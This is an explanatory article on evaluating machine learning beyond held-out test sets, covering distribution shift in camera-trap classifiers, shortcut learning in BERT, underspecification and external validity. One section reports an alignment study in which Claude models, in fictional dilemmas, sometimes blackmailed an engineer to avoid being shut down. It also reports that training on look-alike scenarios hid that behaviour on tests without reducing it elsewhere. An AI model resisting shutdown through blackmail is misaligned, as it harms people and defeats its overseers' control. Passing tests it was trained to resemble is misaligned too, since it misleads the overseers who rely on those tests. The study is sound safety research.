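# Evaluating machine learning on new distributions and new tasks

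## What a held-out test set measures

A machine learning model is a program that people fit to examples rather than write by hand. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with a correct answer, called a label, and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Evaluation measures how well the trained model does on examples outside its training data. Researchers usually get these examples by setting aside a random part of the dataset before training. They can also test the model on data from another source or on a task it was not trained for. These last two kinds of test come closer to measuring what a model's users care about, but their scores are harder to interpret than the score on randomly held-out data, whose meaning and limits are exact.

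Camera traps make a good running example. Ecologists fix a camera in one spot, and a heat or motion sensor triggers it when something passes. Someone then has to identify the animal in each picture. Doing this by hand takes so long that it limits the research, so ecologists would like a model to do it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) assembled 57,868 such images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest for *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Each image is labeled as one of 15 kinds of animal or as empty.

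### Training, validation and test data

A model that has memorised every training picture gets a perfect score on those pictures but may still be useless on new ones. Practitioners therefore divide their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set for model selection, which means comparing versions of the model and settings such as how long to train. They use the test set only at the end, to compute the final score. A test set chosen at random from the same dataset is called a held-out split.

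That is the ideal order of work. According to the slides of the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021), researchers usually download a dataset that somebody else split years ago, train and tune a model without a separate validation set, and compute its test accuracy.

The statistics behind the test score require the examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A distribution is the process, described by probabilities, that generates the examples. Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, and independent if drawing one does not affect which others are drawn. An i.i.d. test is one whose examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training examples.

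Shuffling a dataset and cutting it in two meets the first condition better than the second. A camera trap shoots bursts of up to five frames, about a second apart, and shuffling individual frames can put one frame of a coyote in the training set and the next in the test set. Beery and colleagues kept each burst whole when they split the images into training and validation sets. But even separate bursts from one camera have a lot in common. For this reason, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tests models on African wildlife, computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites, or whole image sequences where the data lack site names, rather than single images.

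### What the i.i.d. test guarantees

Take a fixed model $f$ and a distribution $P$. The true error $\epsilon(f)$ is the probability that $f$ gets an example from $P$ wrong. Nobody can observe it. What one can observe is the test error $\hat\epsilon(f)$, the fraction of $n$ test examples that $f$ gets wrong. Each test example contributes a 0 or a 1, so the test error is an average of $n$ independent draws whose expected value is exactly $\epsilon(f)$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average can stray:

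$$P\big(\lvert \hat\epsilon(f) - \epsilon(f) \rvert \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives the margin at 95% confidence:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test examples, $t$ is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on that distribution, with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, a model that scores 83.0% has a true accuracy between 81.6% and 84.4%. The bound relies on a random split and holds regardless of how the model works, how large it is or how hard the pictures are.

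However, halving the margin takes four times as many examples, because it shrinks with the square root of $n$. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, also derives an approximate margin from the normal distribution. The standard deviation of the test error is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. With 10,000 examples, two standard deviations are therefore at most one percentage point, and about 0.4 points for a model that is right 95% of the time.

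The guarantee fails if the training data contains test examples or close copies of them, which is called contamination, or if a team uses the test set to help choose its model. If the team fixes 20 models in advance and wants all 20 margins to hold at once, it replaces the 2 in front of the exponential with 40. This widens the margin for 10,000 examples from 1.4 to 1.8 points, which is tolerable. Designing a second model in response to the first one's score is a bigger problem, because the second model then depends on the test examples. Dive into Deep Learning recommends consulting a test set as rarely as possible and keeping several, so that an old one can become a validation set.

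The most important limit of the inequality is that its guarantee covers only $P$, the distribution that produced the test examples.

Beery and colleagues picked nine of their 20 cameras at random to test a classifier at new locations, kept one for validation, and trained on images taken on even days at the other ten. They also tested on images taken on odd days at those ten. The classifier got 20.83% of the images wrong at the familiar cameras and 41.08% wrong at the new ones. Retraining without the empty frames made little difference (19.06% and 41.04%). The test set from the familiar cameras held 15,827 images. Treating them all as independent, which is generous, gives a Hoeffding margin of 1.1 points. The error at the new cameras was 20 points higher, but this doesn't violate the bound, which covers only the familiar cameras.

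*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) later found the same pattern in a different dataset, with 323 cameras and 182 species. It scored models by macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and gives each species equal weight. The standard model scored 47.0 on new images from the training cameras and 31.0 on images from other cameras. The score was lower partly because a fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly. The background can become a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is not part of the task.

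The gap persists in newer models. *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) reports a regional gap of 16 to 27 points in Japan that persisted across four pretrained networks. The data were photographs in some regions and video in others, so geography may not account for the whole gap.

### Task, dataset and distribution

People discussing benchmarks often confuse the task, the dataset and the distribution. The task is what people want done, here naming the animal in a picture from a fixed camera. The dataset is one collection of examples that stands in for the task, such as the 57,868 images from the Southwest. The distribution is the process that produces those examples, which includes the cameras and their locations, the light and vegetation there, the animals that walk past, and the sensor that triggers each shot. Nobody can write that process down, and people know it only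 through the examples it produces.

According to the University of Washington course, a classical algorithm solves a precisely defined general problem, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and comes with a proof that it is correct. Machine learning researchers more often define the problem by a specific dataset and use accuracy on a test set in place of a proof.

Koh and colleagues supply notation that makes the camera example exact. They call a group of examples with a common source a domain, and give each domain $d$ its own distribution $P_d$. The training distribution is then a weighted mixture,

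$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

and the test distribution is another mixture with other weights. In an i.i.d. test the weights are the same. In a test on new cameras, every camera with a positive weight in one mixture has weight zero in the other.

A test on new cameras is still an i.i.d. test if the cameras are a random sample of all those in the region, but the independent examples are then cameras rather than images. Beery and colleagues tested on nine cameras. With $n = 9$, the formula gives a margin of 45 points for accuracy averaged over cameras. Thousands of images give a good estimate of accuracy at those nine places but almost no guarantee about accuracy at a tenth.

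### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Here, $x$ is the photograph and $y$ is the species. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* separates three cases by what changes and what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a new wildlife camera photographs animals in front of different bushes, perhaps with an infrared flash instead of a white one, but the correct label for a picture of a bobcat is still "bobcat".

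In label shift, the proportions of the labels, $P(y)$, change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, if deer leave a valley for the winter, the camera there records mostly coyotes. Each camera in Beery and colleagues' data recorded its own mix of species, but the two test sets had similar mixes overall, so label shift probably does not explain why the error doubled.

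Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$. It happens whenever people redraw the categories. For example, DeepFaune, a French animal classifier, labels every squirrel "squirrel", but British conservationists need to tell the protected red squirrel from the invasive grey. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) found that DeepFaune was right on 56.5% of a set of British images under the finer British labels and on 91.4% under its own coarser ones.

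Real shifts usually combine several changes, and they can happen even when the camera stays in place. Beery and colleagues split their data by odd and even days because splitting at a single date would have changed the vegetation and species mix along with the season. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. Without extra training, BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological data, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. The researchers then trained it further on each camera's past images and tested it on the following period. This lowered average accuracy on the twenty cameras with listed results from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to scarce, imbalanced training data as well as to the shift between periods,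 which evidently made a camera's past images a poor sample of its later ones. A more careful training recipe raised the average to 82.2%.

No method can handle every possible distribution shift. If the photographs stayed the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, nothing in the photographs would reveal the change. Any claim that a model will perform well on a new distribution therefore depends on an assumption about how that distribution relates to the old one, and the i.i.d. test cannot check that assumption.

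### A new distribution or a new task

A model may have to handle a new distribution or a new task. With a new distribution, the task stays the same, as when a classifier of Southwestern mammals has to name the same species in images from a camera that wasn't used in training. A test set built to test this is called a shifted test set. With a new task, the model has to produce answers that its training labels don't contain, such as how many animals are in an image or whether a bobcat is the same individual photographed a year earlier.

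The line between a new distribution and a new task is blurred. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tests models in a new region where some of the species are also new. The instruction is still to name the animal, but the model has no training examples for some of the names. Concept shift raises the same difficulty. One textbook gives the example of a problem that changes from telling cats from dogs to telling white animals from black ones, which most people would call a different task. The *Datasets* chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes a spectrum from a fresh sample of the same distribution to distributions so different that they are "essentially different tasks", with a large and poorly understood grey area between.

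As a workable rule, only the distribution is new if the training labels already determine the right answers for the new examples. If someone has to tell or show the model what is wanted, the task is new too. By this rule, distinguishing red from grey squirrels is a new task for DeepFaune, though a modest one.

### How the fixed split became the standard

The practice of testing on a shared dataset with a fixed split grew out of a funding problem. In the mid-1980s, American agencies were wary of artificial intelligence because it had promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation and enlisted the national standards institute, NIST, to create shared speech datasets. One was TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. A prototype appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988, and the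 dataset already had separate training and test parts. Funders could now track progress as a number. *Fairness and Machine Learning* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church as saying that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began offering datasets for download. His collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which let researchers compare their results with earlier ones on the same data.

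MNIST is a set of handwritten digits from 1998. In the original NIST data, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits, so the test set in effect had a shifted distribution. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again. The standard version has 10,000 test images, and current methods classify about 99.87% of them correctly, or all but about 13, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

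ImageNet used the format at a much larger scale. Its makers gathered photographs from the web and paid some 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check the labels. A yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories ran from 2010 to 2017 and became a proving ground for deep learning. By then, evaluation consisted of little more than splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on: researchers may do as they like with the training data, and their models are ranked by performance on the test set.

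A shared held-out test set makes comparing models cheap and exact. One group pays for the labels, and everyone else downloads them. Because two models are tested on the same examples, a difference between their scores cannot come from a difference in the test data.

Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by about 11 points, equal to roughly five years of progress on the benchmark. If each laboratory had collected its own test data instead of using a shared test set, discrepancies of that size would have hidden most of the improvements that researchers were trying to measure. However, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both test sets.

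## Why the goal is a task and not a dataset

Beery and colleagues' classifier made about twice as many errors at new cameras as at familiar ones, and its score on familiar cameras gave no warning of this. The case for testing on other distributions is that held-out splits make such surprises likely in any subject. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who use a model want it to be good at a task.
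2. A dataset stands in for the task, and the way somebody gathered it leaves accidental patterns in it.
3. A random split puts the same patterns in the training set and the test set.
4. A model that has learned the patterns can therefore score as well on the test set as a model that has learned the task, or better.

Premise 3 is the easiest to defend. Both parts of a random split have the same distribution, so a correlation that holds throughout the training set also holds in the test set, apart from sampling error.

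Premise 2 is an empirical claim. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reviewed 107 papers on evaluation failures and found examples in many fields. Some classifiers were trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, so the classifiers could succeed by finding patients who were already being treated. Their performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains, leaving the clinically relevant ones. In a dataset of questions about pictures, a model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a..." was right 87% of the time without using the picture.

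Premise 1 has exceptions. If an ecologist only wants to sort next week's images from ten existing cameras, those images are close to the training distribution, and a held-out split is a reasonable test. The argument applies when people hope to use the model more widely or describe its ability in more general terms.

### What a task is, apart from its data

One objection to premise 1 is that people always specify a task through examples or a written definition, and that if the examples are all there is, it makes no sense to say that a model learned the dataset "instead of" the task.

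*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2021) distinguishes two ways to specify a language task. An intensional specification describes what the outputs should be, usually informally, and relies on notions such as "translation" that it doesn't define. An extensional specification is a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs. To build the dataset from the description, researchers write instructions for the people who supply the examples or labels, and these instructions can be narrower than the description or slightly different from it.

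Researchers can use a description of the task to criticise the dataset, by checking whether the labels are correct and whether the examples represent everything the description covers. A thousand pictures of giraffes with accurate captions would have correct labels, but they would represent the task of describing giraffes better than the task of describing images. Researchers can also test a model without information that the task obviously requires. If the model can answer a dataset's questions about pictures without the pictures, the dataset represents the task poorly.

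Schlangen also explains what would justify saying that a model has learned the task. The test requires a second dataset that is based on the same task description but implements it differently. At a minimum, the same learning algorithm should succeed when trained on the second dataset. It is stronger evidence if the model trained on the first dataset does well on the second without retraining. A shifted test set measures this.

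This answers most of the objection, but descriptions don't settle every case. Schlangen cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showing that people can disagree about whether one sentence follows from another without either making a mistake. For such examples, somebody has to make the description more precise before anyone can mark an answer wrong.

### A toy example

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of bobcats from pictures of coyotes, with equal numbers of each. In the training distribution, 90% of the bobcats stand in front of bushes and 90% of the coyotes stand in front of bare rock. A *background model* uses only the background. An *animal model* uses what it has learned about the animals' appearance and is right 85% of the time, whatever the background.

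The accuracy of the background model is simply the share of pictures in which the background matches the animal:

| Test images | Background model | Animal model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out split, same pattern as in training | 90% | 85% |
| New region, background unrelated to the animal | 50% | 85% |
| New region, pattern reversed | 10% | 85% |

A leaderboard based on the held-out split ranks the background model first. A bigger test set would not change this ranking, because the model's five-point lead is real on the training distribution. But the animal model is better wherever the background matches the animal in fewer than 85% of pictures. A user in another region cannot tell from the held-out scores whether their pictures fall below that threshold.

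Training also favours the shortcut. Suppose a third model can use both the background and the animal model's answer, and the animal model's mistakes are unrelated to the background. When the two clues disagree, the third model does best on the training distribution by following the background, because the background is right 90% of the time overall and the animal model 85%. The third model then gives the same answers as the background model, so a developer who optimises accuracy perfectly on this dataset ends up with the shortcut.

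If the animal model improved to 90%, the two models would tie on the held-out split, and we could not use their scores to choose between them.

### Linzen's critique of language benchmarks

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) makes this argument about language models. The standard practice at the time was to pretrain a model to predict missing words in a huge amount of text, fine-tune it (train it further) on a benchmark's training set, and score it on a test set from the same distribution. Linzen called this "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" (PAID) evaluation. It is pretraining-agnostic because it ranks models without accounting for how much text each was pretrained on.

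Linzen's main example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. To build datasets for this task, researchers gave crowdworkers a sentence and asked them to write another with a given relation to it. A quick way to contradict "the man is sleeping" is to write "the man is not sleeping". Workers were much less likely to use "not" when they had to write a sentence that followed from the first. The word therefore predicted the label "contradiction", and models learned to choose that label when the input contained a negation. This rule fails for "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", where the second sentence follows from the first.

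Linzen separately objected to comparing models pretrained on very different amounts of text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words. A year later, T5 learned from about 130 billion and scored more than 20 points higher on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. A person hears or reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A leaderboard that mixes such models compares combinations of design, data and computing budget. This may suit an engineer who wants the best available model, but it provides little evidence about which design learns efficiently.

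Linzen proposed that experts write controlled test sets showing how a system ought to perform the task, which costs more than hiring crowdworkers. Benchmarks would be used only for testing, and models would learn the task from a separate dataset, preferably from few examples (Yogatama and colleagues had found in 2019 that models needed extensive training for each new task). All models would pretrain on the same standard corpora, some smaller than 100 million words. Researchers would report accuracy for each linguistic phenomenon as well as the average.

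Developers of leading language models have largely stopped doing one thing Linzen criticised, which was fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's own training split. They now give the model the question with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, and use the benchmark only for testing, as Linzen wanted. The complaint about pretraining still applies, since leaderboards still compare models that learned from different amounts of different text. In specialised work such as camera-trap classification, researchers still often train and test on parts of one dataset.

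### Word overlap in BERT

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models learn such shortcuts. They guessed that a model trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs, might learn that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This rule, the lexical overlap heuristic, correctly accepts the step from "The judge was paid by the actor" to "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly accepts the step from "The actor was paid by the judge" to the same conclusion.

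They also tested two narrower versions. Under the subsequence heuristic, a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a sentence implies any of its complete grammatical parts, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

The MNLI training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The heuristic is therefore right in 89% of the cases where it applies, almost exactly as often as the background model in the toy example. The contradicting pairs make up less than 0.07% of the training set. A held-out split of 10,000 pairs would contain about seven of them, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. These pairs are also weak evidence against the heuristic, because 133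 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, and a model could handle those with a separate shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to separate the heuristics from real inference. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose words that made every sentence plausible. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the constructions the test requires, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

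BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the heuristics give the right answer. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, while guessing would have given 50%. Its average accuracy over all of HANS was about 55%, which looks like guessing, and only the separate scores show that BERT was following a rule. Three older models scored 11% or less wherever the heuristics fail.

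The artificial sentences in HANS are harder for people than those in MNLI, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors. Three linguists who did not know the project got 97% right, while crowdworkers got 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. The crowdworkers' accuracy was nearly the same whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or didn't (77%), whereas BERT's errors were almost all in one of these two cases. Because of the vagueness that Schlangen describes, it was often unclear whether a HANS pair was a contradiction or neutral, so McCoy and colleagues merged the two labels.

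Next they retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates. Its accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions of BERT differ by 0.3 points on the held-out test and by 84 to 96 points on sentences where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

That perfect score is also an i.i.d. result, because the new training pairs came from the same templates as the test. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the training data, BERT scored 84% on withheld sentences that began with an adverb such as "probably", but 0% on withheld passives. They also tested BERT on other researchers' dataset of sentences about comparisons. On the examples where word overlap misleads, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had evidently learned something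 beyond the templates, but it was still far from learning the task.

BERT is far weaker than today's models, and its scores on HANS do not predict theirs. The lasting result is that the held-out test barely distinguished a model with this flaw from one without it.

### How much one can expect of a model

Someone might reply that BERT had no fair chance to learn the right rule from MNLI, and that no learner can handle every shift. A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, makes it possible to say when this excuse is good. It concerns tasks with two possible answers. Let $S$ be the source distribution, which supplies the training data, and $T$ the target distribution, where people want to use the model. Then every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

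$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the source distribution, which an i.i.d. test estimates. The second measures how differently the models in the class behave on the two distributions:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big\lvert P_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - P_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \big\rvert$$

In words, take the pair of models whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target, and double the change. The third term is the smallest total error that any single model in the class achieves on both distributions:

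$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big( \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h) \big)$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves this minimum. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

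If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the target. In the earlier example with swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, every model's errors on the two distributions add up to 1. A low score on such a test doesn't show a flaw in the model. Anyone who builds a shifted test set should therefore show that success is possible, for example by testing people or by training a model on both kinds of data. McCoy and colleagues did both. Their retrained BERT did well on both MNLI and HANS, so the original had failed at something that a model of its kind can do.

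A shifted test is still needed despite the theorem. Estimating $d(S,T)$ requires only unlabelled examples from the two distributions, but $\lambda$ depends on labels from both. More importantly, these two terms are the same for every model in the class. Suppose the class contains only the two models from the toy example, and the target is the region where the backgrounds are reversed. The models disagree on 22% of the source pictures and 78% of the target pictures, so half the divergence is 0.56. The animal model has the smaller total error, so $\lambda$ is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The bound on target error is then 0.96 for the background model and 1.01 for the animal model. Their true target errors are 0.90 and 0.15, so the bound holds but ranks the models in the same wrong order as the held-out split.

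### Models that tie on the i.i.d. test

In the toy example, the shortcut beats the animal model on the held-out split, but models can also tie. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one a developer gets may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

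One of the simplest examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A disease with $\beta = 1.3$ per day and $D = 1$ grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$. Testing on held-out early days would not distinguish them. But in this model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 58% at the peak of the second.

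D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

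The effect was much weaker under a more natural shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, the copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. All the copies did about equally badly, so choosing a different seed would have barely improved accuracy.

In language, the team fine-tuned each of five pretrained BERT models 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score was little better for HANS than choosing at random. The correlation was higher for sentences with spelling mistakes, at 0.40 to 0.43, so an i.i.d. score can help somewhat in predicting performance under a shift, depending on the shift.

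A smaller medical example is closer to actual use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but sampling error would not easily explain the difference.

Retraining with another seed will probably not fix a shortcut that the training data reward, such as the chest drains, so the developer needs different data. But when several models tie on i.i.d. accuracy, as in these results, a better one may already be among them, and an additional test can find it without any loss of i.i.d. accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that a result on such a test applies only to the trained model that was tested. To compare two designs or training methods, researchers need to train several models with each.

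### Training on cases like the test

Developers who no longer fine-tune on a benchmark's training split can still end up with a nearly i.i.d. test if they train on material that resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI company Anthropic, which tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model has a goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of trials, averaged over three such tests.

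The researchers generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

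The next experiment used training data less similar to the tests. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant itself has nothing to gain and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of it lowered the rate on the original tests as far as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment.

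Dissimilar data was not enough on its own, and the quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, the rate was 19%.

The dilemmas were a shifted test for Claude Sonnet 4, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the tests had it acting on its own with software tools. Training on near copies of the dilemmas removed most of the shift, so a low rate of misbehaviour afterwards was evidence only about dilemmas of that kind. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They report the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but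 it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

### External validity

These tests lacked external validity. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes a task, such as image classification, from a learning problem, which is a dataset and a metric that stand in for the task, such as ImageNet scored by accuracy. It defines external validity as the degree to which methods and findings carry over from one learning problem to another.

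Internal validity concerns a single learning problem. It requires, for example, that the test set is large enough and that the researchers tuned the competing methods with equal care. Hoeffding's inequality helps determine how large the test set must be. There is no comparable formula for external validity, which researchers have to establish by trying other datasets.

A learning problem includes a metric, so external validity can fail even if the data are good. BLEU, a common automatic score for translations, has sometimes ranked systems in the opposite order from human judges, so a team that improves its BLEU score may be making its translations worse.

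It also matters which finding is supposed to carry over. Liao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer in their meta-review. *Algorithm transfer* means that a method that beats its rivals on one learning problem also beats them on another. *Learning problem transfer* means that as methods in general improve on one problem, they also improve on the other. Neither requires scores to stay the same. On Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, for example, accuracy fell but the ranking hardly changed. A stable ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between two models, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know its score.

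Progress on one dataset doesn't always carry over to another, even when both contain images. Improvements on ImageNet have come with improvements on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images. But the best models on ImageNet are unlikely to be the best at reading chest X-rays, although pretraining on ImageNet does help.

Liao, Taori and Schmidt recommend that researchers test a method on several datasets and metrics that represent the task in different ways, and limit their claims accordingly. People who create a benchmark should try simple methods on it, check whether a model can succeed while ignoring part of the input, and run existing methods on both the new benchmark and older ones. Published research fell short of these recommendations. The 103 papers in their meta-review, sampled from four major conferences between 2016 and 2021, used 4.1 datasets on average, and more than 65% used three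 or fewer.

The right number of datasets depends on the task, and counting them can mislead. Five inference datasets written by crowdworkers under similar instructions may all share the pattern with "not". Ideally, researchers would choose datasets that differ in ways that matter, but Liao, Taori and Schmidt list measuring the similarity between datasets as an open problem. For now, researchers have to rely on their knowledge of the subject and guess which shortcuts are likely.

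### Why no set of tests measures general ability

Several datasets may be better than one, but Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no collection, however large, can measure general ability. Their title refers to a 1974 children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms follow no system, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

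Raji and colleagues find well-known benchmarks similarly unsystematic. GLUE, a predecessor of SuperGLUE, was presented as a test of general language understanding, but all its tasks were in English. Its creators collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file format. ImageNet was meant to cover the visual world broadly, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues do not think adding tasks or pictures would make these benchmarks complete.

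This objection applies to shifted test sets and newly invented tasks as much as to held-out splits. A finite sample can support a claim about a much larger population only if someone can draw the sample at random, as an ecologist can with the cameras in a region. Nobody has a list of everything that "language understanding" includes, so benchmark creators pick tasks they know about and can get data for. A model that does well on 50 varied tasks will probably do better on the next task than a model that does well on one, but we can't calculate a margin of error for that prediction.

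Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as systematic test suites, audits and error analysis, which are meant to find particular weaknesses rather than to score general ability.

The argument from tasks still holds despite this objection if the task has a stated scope. Tests at randomly chosen new cameras can support the claim that a model recognises the mammals of the American Southwest at fixed cameras in that region, but not the claim that it understands images.

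## Building a test set from a different distribution

A score on a shifted test set is evidence only about shifts like the one in the test, so the test's designers should first write down the claim they want the score to support. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from four decades of work on evaluating language technology. It concludes that no way of splitting data is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

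### The written claim

A usable claim specifies what data the model is trained on, what input it can use once deployed, and where it should work. For a camera-trap classifier, the claim might be: "After pretraining on ImageNet and training on labelled images from 243 cameras, the model can identify the species in a single image from any other camera in the same network."

The words "a single image" matter because camera traps take pictures in bursts, and Koh and colleagues note that combining a model's predictions over a burst can improve them. A test may allow or forbid this, but scores under the two rules are not comparable.

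The claim should also specify whether the model may adapt to the new place. A model given a few hundred unlabelled pictures from a new camera may learn what the empty scene looks like. Koh and colleagues distinguish three cases: the model gets no data from the new place, it gets a small unlabelled sample and makes an adjustment that takes little compute, or its developers get a large unlabelled sample and train a separate model for that place. An ecologist with thousands of cameras probably can't train a separate model for each one. The claim should also specify whether the model may pass hard images to a person instead of answering.

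A benchmark also needs a rule on the use of outside data. In the iWildCam 2020 competition, the best entrants first located the animals with MegaDetector, a program trained on a large non-public collection of images. Koh and colleagues left it out of their own experiments, partly because nobody else could control for what it had learned, but they accept results that use it and list them separately.

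The last part of the claim, where the model should work, determines what to hold out. Testing a claim about "any other camera in the same network" requires images from cameras not used in training, while testing one about "the same cameras next year" requires later images from the training cameras.

### Choosing what should differ

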